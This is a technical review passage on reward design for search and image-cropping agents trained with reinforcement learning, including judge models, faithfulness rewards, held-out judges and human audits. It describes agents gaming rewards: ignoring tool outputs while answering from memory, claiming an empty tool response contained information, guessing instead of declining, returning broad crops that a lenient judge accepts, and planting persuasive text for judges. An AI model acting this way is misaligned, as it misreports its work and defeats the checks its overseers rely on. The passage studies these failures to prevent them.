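*TACO* (2026) proposes a reward that comes closer to measuring what the tool output contributes, without needing a judge for the tool step. During training, the agent answers once before it sees the output and again afterwards, and the call's score is the second answer's reward minus the first's. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, a call that corrects a wrong answer scores 1, a call that misleads the agent scores −1, and a call that changes nothing, such as a crop the agent ignores, scores 0.

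A search that only confirms what the agent remembered also scores 0. This need not discourage checking, because the average score over a class of questions equals the gain in accuracy from searching, and in this sense the comparison measures necessity. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, following the search corrected 95 answers and spoiled 45, so both the average score per search and the gain in accuracy would be 0.05.

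A before-and-after reward is less reliable as a measure of whether the output's content mattered. Wang, Peng and colleagues found that most of DeepEyes's shift toward the correct answer after a call also occurred with the wrong crop. A before-and-after reward could give the agent credit for that shift. Comparing the answer after the real output with the answer after a wrong one would remove most of this credit, but it would require generating another answer for every call.

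## Tying answers to retrieved evidence in search agents

A judge can see whether a crop shows slippers. Search results are harder to assess, because one query may return five documents with only one sentence that matters, and the agent may paraphrase it or combine it with others. Ma and colleagues point out that code also tends to fail visibly, with an error or a wrong value, whereas an agent that ignores its search results can still write a fluent and correct answer. If an agent searches for the first animal in orbit and answers "Laika", the log looks the same whether the name came from a page or from memory.

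Rewarding search agents only for correct answers can weaken the tie between their answers and the evidence they retrieve. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports a test of Search-R1, an open method that rewards agents for exactly matching the reference answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 47 percent of held-out questions when the documents lacked the evidence. Within 100 training steps, this rate fell to between 3 and 14 percent in three runs. Declining and answering wrongly both earn zero reward, so guessing can only raise the reward. The model may have recalled some of the extra answers correctly from memory, but it could not have based any of them on the missing evidence.

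### Tool-call hacking

Ma and colleagues call the general problem tool-call hacking. They define it as an agent earning high training rewards by making well-formed calls and giving correct answers, while its reasoning and actions don't causally depend on what the tools return. They describe two symptoms. The agent comes to use the same tool or pattern of calls whatever the question, and its reasoning and answer stay the same when the tool outputs are meaningfully changed.

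To track the first symptom, they measured how evenly an agent spreads its calls over K tools:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K

where p₁ is the share of calls that go to the first tool, and so on. An even spread gives 1, and exclusive use of one tool gives 0. For DeepResearcher, an existing search agent with rewards for format and correct answers, H fell during training. For an agent trained with their own method, Proof-of-Use, it fluctuated at first and then settled at an intermediate value. They also trained DeepResearcher+, a version of DeepResearcher with the same tools as their own agent. It sent 94.6 percent of its calls to web search and only 3.2 percent to the browser, which opens the pages that the search finds. If the remaining 2.2 percent went to the third tool, a knowledge graph, H was about 0.22.

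However, a narrow choice of tools is weak evidence of hacking, because an agent could send every query to web search and still base its answers entirely on the results, while another could spread its calls evenly and ignore what they return. Web search alone may also be enough for short factual questions. The narrowing does suggest that DeepResearcher chooses its tools badly, and so does a test on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Adding an irrelevant tool lowered DeepResearcher's score from 38.9 to 31.8, while the Proof-of-Use agent's score fell only from 45.6 to 43.9.

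The evidence for the second symptom is a single printed example, in which Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool's response with the word "content". DeepResearcher moved on to its next check after writing that it had found the information, so it also misreported the tool's response. The Proof-of-Use agent marked the response as unhelpful and decided to try another tool. Ma and colleagues say this contrast holds across questions and steps, but they give no rate for either agent.

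### The rewards in Proof-of-Use

In Proof-of-Use, every document or passage a tool returns has an identifier. From its second step onward, the agent must begin its reasoning by stating, yes or no, whether the last results were helpful. If it says yes, it must also cite the identifiers of the results that helped. Three rewards build on this protocol.

A step earns a citation reward of +1 if its verdict and citations have the right format, agree with each other and refer to results that exist, and −1 otherwise. The agent receives the average over its steps. Because the reward depends only on form, an agent that wrote "yes" and cited the first result every time would get the full reward, whatever that result contained.

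The sensitivity reward is meant to catch such an agent. Training picks one correctly cited step at random and alters the evidence. If the agent had said yes, unrelated text replaces the cited results. If it had said no, a passage written by a language model to look relevant replaces one of the results. Let q be the probability that the agent gives to "yes" with the real results, and q′ the probability after the change. The reward is

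- q − q′ if the agent had said yes
- q′ − q if the agent had said no

The answer reward combines two scores from a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, one for correctness and one for support, meaning how well the cited evidence backs the answer. The support score is zero if the agent made no valid citation. The total reward is the average of the citation, sensitivity and answer rewards, or −1 if the overall format is invalid.

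Suppose the agent says a page about Laika was helpful with probability 0.9, and this probability falls to 0.3 when the page is about something else. The sensitivity reward is 0.6. With a citation reward of 1 and an answer reward of 0.8, the total is (1 + 0.6 + 0.8)/3 = 0.8. If the probability stayed at 0.9 for both pages, the sensitivity reward would be zero and the total would be 0.6.

The weight on support changes during training:

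answer reward = α · support + (1 − α) · correctness, where α = σ(κ(τ − c))

Here c is a running average of the agent's accuracy, τ is a threshold, κ sets how sharply α changes around that threshold, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. As c rises, α falls. With invented settings of τ = 0.5 and κ = 10, α is 0.88 when the agent is right 30 percent of the time and 0.12 when it is right 70 percent of the time. The table gives the total reward for three kinds of answer, with the citation and sensitivity rewards kept at 1 and 0.6.

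| Answer | Early (α = 0.88) | Late (α = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and supported | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Correct but unsupported | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Wrong but supported | 0.83 | 0.57 |

An agent that answers correctly but cites evidence that doesn't support its answer loses 0.29 in reward early in training and only 0.04 later. Weighting support more heavily at first makes sense, because a weak agent can usually find an answer that its evidence supports before it can find the right one. But by the end, the reward does little to stop an agent from answering correctly from memory and citing pages that don't contain the answer.

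### A test of the verdict

The sensitivity reward depends on the agent's one-word verdict, not its answer. Since the replacement text is off topic, the agent only has to notice whether a page concerns the question. It could label a page about Laika helpful and an unrelated page unhelpful, and still answer from memory both times. Testing the verdict takes little computation, because the training software can reuse most of its earlier work and read a single probability. Testing the answer would require the agent to continue from the altered evidence to a final answer, perhaps through several more searches.

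The reward for cases in which the agent said no could have the side effect of making agents easier to mislead. The agent gets a higher reward if it comes to regard the inserted passage as helpful, but that passage only has to look relevant and need not be true. Calling a passage helpful isn't the same as believing it, but Yang and colleagues found that agents already adopt plausible falsehoods from search results about two-thirds of the time. Researchers could test for this effect by inserting false passages into the finished agent's search results and counting the answers that change.

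### What Proof-of-Use improved

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HotpotQA and 2Wiki, two sets of questions that require facts from several pages, and tested it on these and five other sets. The table compares the trained model with DeepResearcher+ by a judge model's verdict on the answers and by F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference.

| Questions | Judge, DeepResearcher+ | Judge, Proof-of-Use | F1, DeepResearcher+ | F1, Proof-of-Use |
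|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 61.7 | 67.2 | 50.3 | 54.9 |
| 2Wiki | 67.4 | 78.0 | 61.2 | 68.3 |
| Natural Questions | 58.7 | 67.2 | 37.9 | 45.5 |
| TriviaQA | 82.1 | 89.6 | 76.0 | 77.6 |
| MuSiQue | 26.5 | 34.1 | 23.0 | 29.0 |
| Bamboogle | 70.4 | 74.6 | 68.9 | 69.5 |
| PopQA | 54.5 | 61.2 | 51.1 | 55.7 |

The agent improved on every set by both measures, so chance is an unlikely explanation even though most sets had only 512 questions. The gains average 7.2 points by the judge's verdict and 4.6 by F1. The gain may be larger by the judge's verdict partly because Proof-of-Use also trains on a judge's verdict of correctness, and the agent may have learned to phrase its answers in ways that judges accept.

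The comparison doesn't isolate the three rewards either, because the Proof-of-Use agent was first fine-tuned on trajectories from GPT-5. The fine-tuning can't have been enough by itself, since an agent with only that stage scored 45.5 on HotpotQA and 41.9 on 2Wiki.

Training curves give some idea of what each part contributes. Altering the evidence at two steps instead of one made training steadier and improved final performance. With a fixed mix of support and correctness, the agent learned more slowly and performed worse at the end. Without the support score, training became unstable and often collapsed. These results suggest that the rewards help the agent learn, but the curves only measure performance, which can improve for reasons other than the agent relying on its evidence.

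Ma and colleagues therefore don't directly measure whether the finished agent's answers rely on what it retrieved. Based on their definition of tool-call hacking, the right experiment would be a perturbation test of both agents' answers on the same questions. Until someone runs it, the best-supported claim is that Proof-of-Use makes search agents more accurate and better at choosing tools.

### Scoring the links between searches, reasoning and answers

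Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, define three kinds of faithfulness, one for each link in a search agent's trajectory:

- Think-search faithfulness: the agent's query follows from the reasoning before it. A judge model or a smaller text-entailment model decides.
- Information-think faithfulness: the reasoning after a search makes proper use of the results. A judge model decides.
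- Think-answer faithfulness: the last piece of reasoning supports the answer. A program checks whether the answer's text appears in it.

Among the existing agents tested first, one version of Search-R1 did well on the first link, with 93.5 percent of its queries on Natural Questions following from its reasoning. It did worse on the second link, scoring 68.5 percent on Natural Questions and 56.4 percent on HotpotQA. Another version, trained with an added format reward, answered slightly more Natural Questions correctly (48.8 percent compared with 48.0), but its information-think score was 24.1 percent and its think-answer score was 3.2 percent. It often went from one search to the next without discussing the results, until it ran out of turns. In one case it wrote that it needed to find out who got the first Nobel Prize in Physics, then immediately answered "Wilhelm Röntgen".

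The low scores show that a reader couldn't trace the answer through the agent's written reasoning, which is a defect in itself. They don't prove that this agent ignored its search results, since an agent can use a page without mentioning it.

A high score is also limited evidence of faithfulness, because the judge's instructions are looser than the paper's definition. The definition requires a valid summary, synthesis or deduction from the results, while the judge only has to check whether the reasoning "considers the retrieved information". In one of the paper's examples, an agent looking for Louisa Goldman's husband retrieves a passage that names Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as a banker's parents, then writes that there is no information about her husband. Xu and colleagues rightly call this unfaithful, but a judge could reasonably decide that the agent had considered the passage and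 misread it.

Their training method, VERITAS, adds two of the scores to the reward for an exactly correct answer:

R = R_EM + 0.05 · R_info-think + 0.02 · R_think-answer

The reward leaves out think-search faithfulness because it was already high. With both links intact, a correct answer earns 1.07 and a wrong answer earns 0.07. Larger faithfulness weights lowered performance. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B model replaces the large judge during training to save time. It agreed with one of the paper's authors on 91 of 100 examples.

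VERITAS introduces its rewards in the opposite order to Proof-of-Use. The agent is rewarded only for correct answers for one epoch (a full pass through the training questions), and the faithfulness rewards then phase in over half an epoch. The table gives the percentage-point change from Search-R1 for the version that adds only the information-think reward.

| Questions | Information-think faithfulness | Exactly correct answers |
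|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | +17.1 | +0.4 |
| TriviaQA | +7.6 | +0.9 |
| PopQA | +12.4 | +1.3 |
| HotpotQA | +10.4 | +0.8 |
| 2Wiki | +0.5 | +4.2 |
| MuSiQue | +4.8 | +0.5 |
| Bamboogle | +9.3 | +3.1 |
| Average | +8.9 | +1.6 |

The accuracy gain is small but probably not luck, since three runs of this version averaged between 44.2 and 44.6 percent, compared with 43.1 for Search-R1. Think-answer faithfulness also rose, from 80.8 to 86.9 percent, although this version wasn't trained on it.

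Xu and colleagues conclude that more faithful reasoning leads to better answers, but the individual results don't fit this well. Accuracy improved most on 2Wiki, where faithfulness hardly changed, and least on Natural Questions, where faithfulness improved most. The Search-R1 version with a format reward also averaged 0.5 points higher in accuracy than the ordinary version, even though its information-think score was 24.5 points lower. The extra reward may help for some other reason, such as giving the agent something to learn from on questions it always gets wrong.

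The faithfulness gains need independent confirmation too, because the model that supplied the training reward also scored the finished agents. The paper uses a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate existing agents, but that doesn't solve the problem for the VERITAS results.

This matters for a finding that the paper describes as reward hacking. Applying the information-think reward from the start of training, rather than after a delay, gave higher faithfulness (76.6 percent versus 69.7) but lower accuracy (43.3 percent versus 44.7). An agent would produce this pattern if it learned to mention its search results without using them, or if it reasoned more from them but explored fewer ways of answering. The agent rewarded from the start was still at least as accurate as Search-R1. Human labels on trajectories from both the early-start and delayed-start agents would help distinguish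 these explanations.

### Rewards for a chain of citations

Another approach is to require an answer that readers can check against its sources. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, do this for questions that require a series of discoveries. Suppose a question describes the plot of a novel and asks which university its author attended. Before training, a language model breaks the question into a rubric, a list of statements to check:

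1. Novel X has this plot.
2. Person Y wrote novel X.
3. Person Y attended university Z.

A judge then checks whether the agent's final response names X, Y and Z, and whether the pages it cites support each statement. Finally, a program checks that every supported statement connects to the answer through other supported statements. If the cited pages support statements 1 and 3 but not 2, the novel has no link to the university, so only statement 3 counts and the rubric score is 1/3 instead of 2/3.

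The reward for an attempt is

R = 0.7 · correct + 0.3 · correct · (rubric score / best rubric score in the group)

A correct answer with the best chain of evidence in its group earns a reward of 1. A correct answer with half as much evidence earns 0.85, and a wrong answer earns 0. The judge considers at most 20 cited pages, so the agent can't satisfy the rubric by citing everything it finds.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter agent with this reward and with parts of it removed. The table gives accuracy averaged over four search benchmarks.

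| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 30.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then correctness reward | 28.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then full rubric reward | 36.6 |
| The same, without requiring names | 34.3 |
| The same, without the connection check | 31.9 |
| The same, with rubric scores for wrong answers too | 27.1 |

In these tests, the agent could use 128,000 tokens of context, twice as many as in training. The agent trained with only a correctness reward had learned to stop early, often after checking just the last clues in a question, so it made poor use of the extra context. Removing the connection check lowered the score by 4.7 points because the agent learned to find entities that fitted single statements but were unrelated to its answer.

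The last row seems to conflict with FaithEyes, where tool use collapsed when the tool reward depended on a correct answer. One difference is that Zhang and colleagues gave zero reward to attempts that ran out of tokens or tool calls, which happened often early in training. Suppose six of eight attempts run out and the other two give wrong answers, with rubric rewards of 0.3 and 0.15. The group's mean reward is 0.056, so both wrong attempts get a positive advantage and training makes them more likely. So whether to reward good steps in failed attempts may depend on how the other attempts in the group fail.

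The rubric reward also improved support. On questions that all versions of a larger, 30-billion-parameter agent answered correctly, the correctness-only version had evidence connected to its answer for 4.0 of 10.1 statements on average, compared with 5.2 for the version with the rubric reward. Even with the rubric reward, about a third of the statements had no cited support.

The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, matched human judgments on 95.1 percent of 164 rubric statements. But the attempts in this check came from an agent that had been fine-tuned and not trained with reinforcement learning. An agent trained against the judge may write responses that the judge misgrades more often, so repeating the check after reinforcement learning would be more informative.

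An agent could earn the full rubric reward without relying on its searches to reach the answer. If it already remembered the novel, the author and the university, it could look up each one and cite the pages it found. This would be nearly as good for a reader, who could still verify every step. That makes support from the cited pages a sensible training target, and a judge can assess it from the response and those pages alone.

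### Rubrics for research reports

Breaking a question into statements works when the question has one answer and a known structure, but a request for a report on treatments for a disease has neither. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent on such requests, using rubrics that change during training. A language model searches the web and then writes the first rubric for each request. At every training step, it compares several of the agent's reports and adds positive criteria for useful content that some of them contain and negative criteria for bad habits.

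Search agents can develop a habit of copying passages word for word from search results. Copied text is certain to match its source, so it raises a citation precision score without showing any understanding. Rewarding support encourages copying because it is the safest way to ensure that every sentence is supported. A negative criterion can reduce the reward for reports that copy.

To limit the number of criteria, the method keeps those on which the reports' scores differ most and drops any on which all reports score the same. The second rule could be a problem for negative criteria. If every report in a group copies its sources, they all score the same on a criterion against copying, so the method drops it and the criterion can't discourage the copying.

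The agent's average score on four report-writing benchmarks rose from 53.9 after fine-tuning to 65.6 after reinforcement learning. Most of this gain doesn't depend on changing the rubrics, since removing the new criteria lowered scores by at most about 2 points in a shorter comparison. After 500 training steps, agents averaged 56.7 with initial rubrics grounded in a web search and 55.6 with rubrics written without one. Shao and colleagues also added a separate reward for citations, but performance was comparable when they continued a training run with and without it.

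*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) combines similar reward terms with fixed weights of 0.5 for the rubric, 0.2 for format, 0.2 for citation quality and 0.1 for sufficient use of search tools. The last term can reward searches that contribute nothing, just as bonuses for cropping can reward crops that don't help.

Counting citations can also exaggerate support. If five news sites reprint one agency report, a reader who sees five citations may think that five sources agree. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes a way to test whether training encourages such exaggeration. It fixes the retrieved documents and trains only the final answer, with a reward based on a seven-level grounding label and none for correctness. When all the support traces back to one source, no truthful answer can deserve more than level 3, so a higher label means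 either the judge made a mistake or the agent has learned to pass off copies as confirmation. A separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores the answers before and after training.

Copies can also keep an agent from finding the original source. In the *EchoSpec* experiments, agents reached the primary evidence in 53–72 percent of trajectories when one page echoed a claim, but in 20–31 percent when eight pages did. The copies filled the top search results, and the agents stopped looking. A reward that checks only whether cited pages support the answer would not discourage agents from stopping at the copies, because the copies do support it.

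### Rewarding the effect of the evidence

Two methods from August 2026 try to reward agents directly for relying on retrieved results. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) compares how likely the model was to write the reasoning and search query that followed a set of results when those results were visible and when they were hidden. The agent gets a higher reward if the results made that step more likely. This covers everything the agent writes in the step, so it is a broader test than the single verdict in Proof-of-Use. However, copying a sentence from a page would score very well, since the model would be unlikely to produce that exact sentence with the page hidden. The method adds this reward to one for correct answers, which limits the benefit of pointless copying but doesn't remove it.

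*Search-G1* (2026) uses the model's internal representations to estimate whether the agent needs to search to answer a question (necessity) and whether an answer given after a search depends on what the search returned (reliance). The paper argues that both estimates are needed, because rewarding reliance alone can encourage redundant searches, and rewarding necessity alone doesn't distinguish an agent that uses its evidence from one that searches and then answers from memory. In the main tests, the trained agent searched less than other search agents while achieving competitive accuracy, and its answers depended more on the evidence in counterfactual comparisons. The estimates have to be updated throughout training because each change to the agent also changes the representations they are based on.

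## How agents exploit a judge's reward

When an agent's reward depends on a judge model, the agent can raise it either by using its tools better or by producing more of whatever the judge wrongly approves. GRPO reinforces whichever behavior is more common among the high-scoring attempts.

Suppose a judge approves a crop that doesn't help with the slippers question. Any of these could be the reason:

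- The judge misread the evidence, for example by taking a blue rope for a pair of slippers.
- The rubric rewards the wrong property. A crop of nearly the whole boat does contain the slippers, so a judge that checks only for that is right to accept it.
- The agent influenced the judge, for example by putting text of its own where the judge would read it.

The distinction matters because the repairs differ. A more accurate judge would reject the rope but still accept the boat.

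### Why broad crops can pay

Suppose an agent can crop in two ways. Its precise crops hit the target 60 percent of the time. The judge accepts 95 percent of the hits and 5 percent of the misses, so a precise crop earns an average tool score of

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.59

Its broad crops take in much of the picture and contain the target 98 percent of the time. The target looks small in them, so the judge accepts only 70 percent of those that contain it. A broad crop still earns more:

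0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.69

The tool reward therefore favors broad crops in this example. The judge rejects 30 percent of the broad crops that contain the target, compared with 5 percent of the precise ones, but broad crops miss the target so rarely that they still receive a higher average reward. They would lose this advantage if the judge accepted only about 60 percent of those that contain the target.

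Whether the judge or the rubric is at fault depends on what the rubric requires. If the target has to be easy to see, the judge is misreading many of the broad crops it accepts. If the crop only has to contain the target, the judge's mistakes are the broad crops it rejects. The table compares this judge with two perfect judges, assuming that the target is easy to see in every precise hit and in no broad crop.

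| Judge | Precise crop | Broad crop |
|---|---|---|
| The judge in the example | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Perfect at checking whether the crop contains the target | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Perfect at checking whether the target is easy to see | 0.60 | 0 |

With the looser rubric, a more accurate judge makes matters worse, because the lead of broad crops grows from 0.10 to 0.38.

Something very similar happened in practice when Liu and colleagues left crop size out of their reward, and their agent learned to return the entire picture. The model that checked whether the crops were sufficient was right, since the entire picture does contain enough to answer the question. The sensitivity reward in Proof-of-Use also has a rubric problem, because it tests the agent's verdict on a page rather than its answer.

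Hou and colleagues foresaw "lazy crops", or large, uninformative boxes, when they trained CodeV. Such boxes are rare in their fine-tuning examples, and they describe a rubric that directs the judge to a crop's main content, so a crop showing a small target in a cluttered scene should fail. However, the judge prompt they print is looser. It gives full marks to an image that clearly contains at least one object from the question and doesn't mention size or clutter, so the score largely depends on how the judge interprets "clearly".

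FaithEyes shrinks large images to at most about 1,008 by 1,008 pixels before judging them. Wang and colleagues present this as a way to lighten the judge's work, but it is also a further safeguard. CodeV's crop of 7,000 by 4,000 pixels would shrink about fivefold in each direction, reducing a pair of slippers from 50 by 40 pixels to about 10 by 8. A judge would have trouble seeing them, so the crop should fail. Wang and colleagues also fine-tune the judge to reject large, imprecise crops and accept precise crops of small objects that look blurred.

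A rubric can also be too lenient. CodeV's judge gives full marks to a crop that shows the woman but not the mailbox, which might teach the agent to stop after cropping one object. The accuracy results show no sign of this. On HR-Bench 8K, TAPO scored 60.2 percent on questions about several objects, up from 54.8 with an accuracy-only reward, and 81.2 percent on questions about one object, down from 82.8. But the agent can sometimes find both objects in the full picture, so these scores are weak evidence about its crops.

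### An easy reward for an untrained agent

When Hou and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-VL-7B without fine-tuning it first, training was unstable. The agent exploited the tool reward when it was easy to obtain, and avoided code entirely once the researchers added penalties. They don't describe the exploit or say how often it occurred, so it could have come from the judge misreading something or from a loose rubric.

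Fine-tuning probably helps by raising the score of honest tool use enough to compete with tricks. Suppose an untrained agent's honest crops earn an average tool score of 0.1, while some trick earns 0.3. Reinforcement learning will then make the trick more common. If fine-tuning raises the average for honest crops to 0.59, the trick no longer has an advantage. But fine-tuning doesn't fix the judge, so a trick that earned 0.7 would still become more common if the agent found it.

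During CodeV's training, the tool reward rose while the agent wrote shorter responses and made fewer tool calls. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that TAPO discourages reward hacking through long reasoning or needless calls. These trends are good evidence against those two habits, but an agent that had switched to one broad crop per question could produce the same curves. Plotting crop size alongside them would help rule this out.

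### How much weight the judge should have

Wang and colleagues tested when increasing the tool reward lowers accuracy, a form of over-optimization. They trained FaithEyes with tool-reward weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, keeping the reward for a correct answer at 1. The share of attempts with an on-target image rose until the weight reached about 0.2 and then leveled off. Accuracy peaked at 0.2 and fell at higher weights, most sharply on the reasoning benchmarks.

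They attribute the fall to an agent that gives up correct answers to make calls that the judge scores highly. The reward permits this, just as a flat bonus does. With a weight of 0.8, an agent that is right 90 percent of the time without a tool would earn more by calling one and being right 15 percent of the time (0.15 + 0.8 = 0.95).

But lower accuracy doesn't prove the agent fooled its judge. At the higher weights, evaluation by a separate, larger judge showed no decline in on-target images, and the agent still made about one call per question. Perhaps the agent got better at satisfying a sound tool reward and learned less about answering questions, because crop quality accounted for more of the advantage within each group. The weight would then be too high even if the judge made no mistakes.

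The weight on the tool score also affects whether training favors broad crops. Suppose, as before, that the agent answers 90 percent of questions correctly after an on-target crop and 85 percent after an off-target one, and that broad crops also give 85 percent. With precise crops, the agent is then right 88 percent of the time (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.85), 3 percentage points more than with broad crops. Broad crops score about 0.097 higher on the tool score. These advantages cancel out at a tool weight of about 0.31, so training favors precise crops below that weight and broad crops above it.

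A developer can't easily calculate this threshold, because it depends on error rates that nobody has measured. The threshold also changes during training, because precise crops add less accuracy as the agent gets better at reading the full picture. A weight that was safe at the start may therefore become too high.

FaithEyes rewards the share of calls that help, which might also discourage exploration. This is an inference from the formula, and Wang and colleagues did not observe it. After one helpful call, the share is already 1. If a second call has a 50 percent chance of being helpful, the expected share falls to 0.75, which lowers the expected reward by 0.05 at a weight of 0.2. A second call then increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points. The agent might skip useful checks, or prefer one safe, broad crop to an overview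 followed by a close-up. FaithEyes averages 0.8 to 0.9 calls per question, which fits this explanation but also fits an agent that seldom needs a second crop.

### Small error rates can grow

A judge can do well on a test set and still make a poor reward, because its average accuracy matters less than its accuracy on the responses the agent learns to produce. Suppose one response in 1,000 is wrong but has a superficial feature that makes the judge approve it 80 percent of the time. On ordinary responses, this adds only 0.08 percentage points to the judge's error rate. But an agent that answers 30 percent of questions correctly could raise its average reward from 0.30 to 0.80 by including that feature in every response.

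*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studied judges that compare responses to reasoning problems with a reference answer, and found that superficial patterns led them to approve wrong responses. Mid-sized judges may balance accuracy and robustness better than larger ones, so choosing a larger judge is not a dependable solution. Prompting judges to reason before giving a verdict didn't reliably help either.

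Training the judge on additional examples designed to correct the weakness did help, and so did removing the question from its prompt, which significantly reduced false approvals. However, a judge of image crops needs the question to determine what to look for.

In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), a hardened judge approved an average of 42 wrong responses per run during GRPO on mathematics problems, compared with 655 for the original judge. This is strong evidence that better judge training can help, but an agent may still find weaknesses that the judge's developers didn't anticipate.

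Both papers test judges of written answers. Neither Hou and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report how often their image judges wrongly approved a crop at different points in training, so it is unclear whether these mistakes became more common.

### When the agent influences its judge

A judge that reads an agent's written reasoning may give persuasive reasoning a higher score even if the work is no better. TAPO and FaithEyes avoid this by withholding the reasoning and code from the judge, although an agent's program could still put persuasive text in its output.

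Self-judging adds another risk, because the agent and judge may make the same errors. If a model mistakes the blue rope for slippers, it may crop the rope as the agent and approve the crop as the judge. Training would then reinforce the error. The outside judge's verdicts on FaithEyes don't suggest that this was common, but they can't rule it out for particular kinds of object.

In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared self-judging with an outside judge. Their method, SMITH, trains a model to write small Python tools and to use them. For each kind of problem, the model sees four solved examples and writes a tool. An evaluator model then tries the tool on 16 hidden questions, and a judge separately scores the quality of the tool's code and description.

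The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-8B in percent before training and after training with each judge. The outside judge was the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Tasks | Before training | Outside judge | Self-judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tasks used in training | 72.6 | 79.4 | 74.7 |
| New reasoning tasks | 72.2 | 81.7 | 85.9 |
| Questions about large tables | 42.4 | 56.7 | 54.5 |
| Questions about pictures | 17.3 | 28.7 | 16.3 |

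Self-judging gave the best result on new reasoning tasks but removed all improvement on picture questions. The judges compared differ both in size and in whether they share the agent's weights, so it is unclear which difference mattered. The comparison also measures accuracy, not whether the agent's scores for its own tools became inflated.

SMITH's evaluator suggests a way to control drift in an agent that judges itself. The evaluator is a copy of the agent that Tam and colleagues refresh periodically, so it stays fixed between refreshes. If a judge worked the same way, developers could check each new copy before using its verdicts. But copies that are too old can also cause problems. A 4-billion-parameter version of SMITH reached 66.9 percent accuracy on new reasoning tasks without refreshing the evaluator, compared with 78.3 percent for the full method.

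### Held-out judges and human audits

A held-out judge scores the agent's attempts without supplying any reward. Suppose that in the broad-crop example, a held-out judge treats precise crops like the training judge but accepts only half of the broad crops that contain the target. As the agent switches from precise to broad crops, the training judge's tool score rises from 0.59 to 0.69, while the held-out judge's falls from 0.59 to 0.49. Developers would see from this divergence that something was wrong. If both judges accepted any crop containing the target, both scores would rise and developers would get no warning.

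Running a second judge on a sample of attempts takes some computation. That judge also becomes less independent if developers use its scores to choose their training settings. Wang and colleagues chose a tool weight of 0.2 partly because the evaluation judge's score had nearly stopped rising at that weight. Choosing among four settings optimizes only mildly for the judge's score, but repeating this over hundreds of experiments could select settings that the judge mistakenly scores too high.

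Human audits can catch mistakes that two models share. They work best on attempts that the training judge approved, because any successful exploit will be among them. If 5 percent of approved crops are useless, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one useless crop. Auditing 60 crops at each of ten points in training would require 600 human labels, which is modest work for crops but could be a lot for long search trajectories.

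The instructions matter as much as the number. If annotators only check whether a crop contains the target, they will approve the broad crops too, so they need to judge whether the crop makes the question easier to answer.

### Judges with tools

Some judging mistakes come from asking a language model to do something that a program does better. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained judges to write and run Python code before giving a verdict. In one example, judges compared two letters that should each be entirely in capitals and contain at least 40 Os. Qwen3-8B, judging without code, counted 23 Os in one letter and 20 in the other, and preferred the one with lowercase words. The trained judge ran a short program that counted 58 and 60 Os and detected the lowercase text, so the judge chose correctly.

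Simply giving a judge a code interpreter may not help. The table shows the percentage of the time that judges scored a correct response above an incorrect one on PPE Correctness, a benchmark covering mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following.

| Judge | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.1 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning | – | 70.3 |

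Code made the untrained Qwen judge worse and the Gemini judge better, so the benefit seems to depend on how well the model can already use code. Xu, Chen and colleagues also trained judges with and without code on the same data. The judges with code were better at judging reasoning and instruction-following but slightly worse at judging chat and safety.

They used their judges to pick the best of several responses, not as a reward for training another model. This is a much weaker test of exploitation, because the model writing the responses never learns from the verdicts. Even the trained judge ranked nearly 30 percent of the benchmark's pairs wrongly, which leaves plenty of mistakes for an agent to find.

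For image crops, the most useful tool may be a program that measures how much of the picture a crop covers. A limit of 25 percent would reject CodeV's crop of 73 percent of the recycling-bin picture but allow the agent's successful crop of the woman and the mailbox, which covers 21 percent. However, other questions may need a wider view, and an agent could learn to keep every crop just under the limit. Lowering the reward gradually as crops get larger would avoid a sharp cutoff, but it could encourage crops that are too tight.

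### Separate reward axes

Tam and colleagues keep the judge's score as a separate reward axis with its own coefficient, instead of adding it to the reward for tools that work. They conclude that separating the quality of the process from the correctness of the outcome is essential for good performance across domains. Their main ablation removes the judge altogether, so it doesn't test this claim. Without the judge, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 78.3 to 67.8 percent on new reasoning tasks and from 40.4 to 18.3 percent on large tables, but stayed at 42.6 percent on picture questions. The drops are evidence that the judge's score is useful, but testing the separation would require a version that adds the same score to the main reward.

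Separate axes don't necessarily stop an agent from trading correctness for approval. If the training algorithm subtracts the group mean from each axis and then adds the weighted results, the advantages are the same as with one combined reward.

Separating correctness and the judge's score into two axes can increase the judge's influence if each axis is also divided by its own standard deviation. Suppose a group has two correct attempts that each get 0.5 from the judge and two wrong ones that each get 0.6. Adding these scores to a correctness score of 1 or 0 gives rewards of 1.5 and 0.6, so training favors the correct attempts. With separate axes of equal weight, the correct attempts get +1 for correctness and −1 from the judge, and the wrong ones get the reverse. Every attempt then totals zero, so a difference of 0.1 in the judge's score cancels the entire signal from correctness.

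A more dependable benefit is that developers can watch the two scores separately and investigate if the judge's score keeps rising while the share of working tools doesn't.

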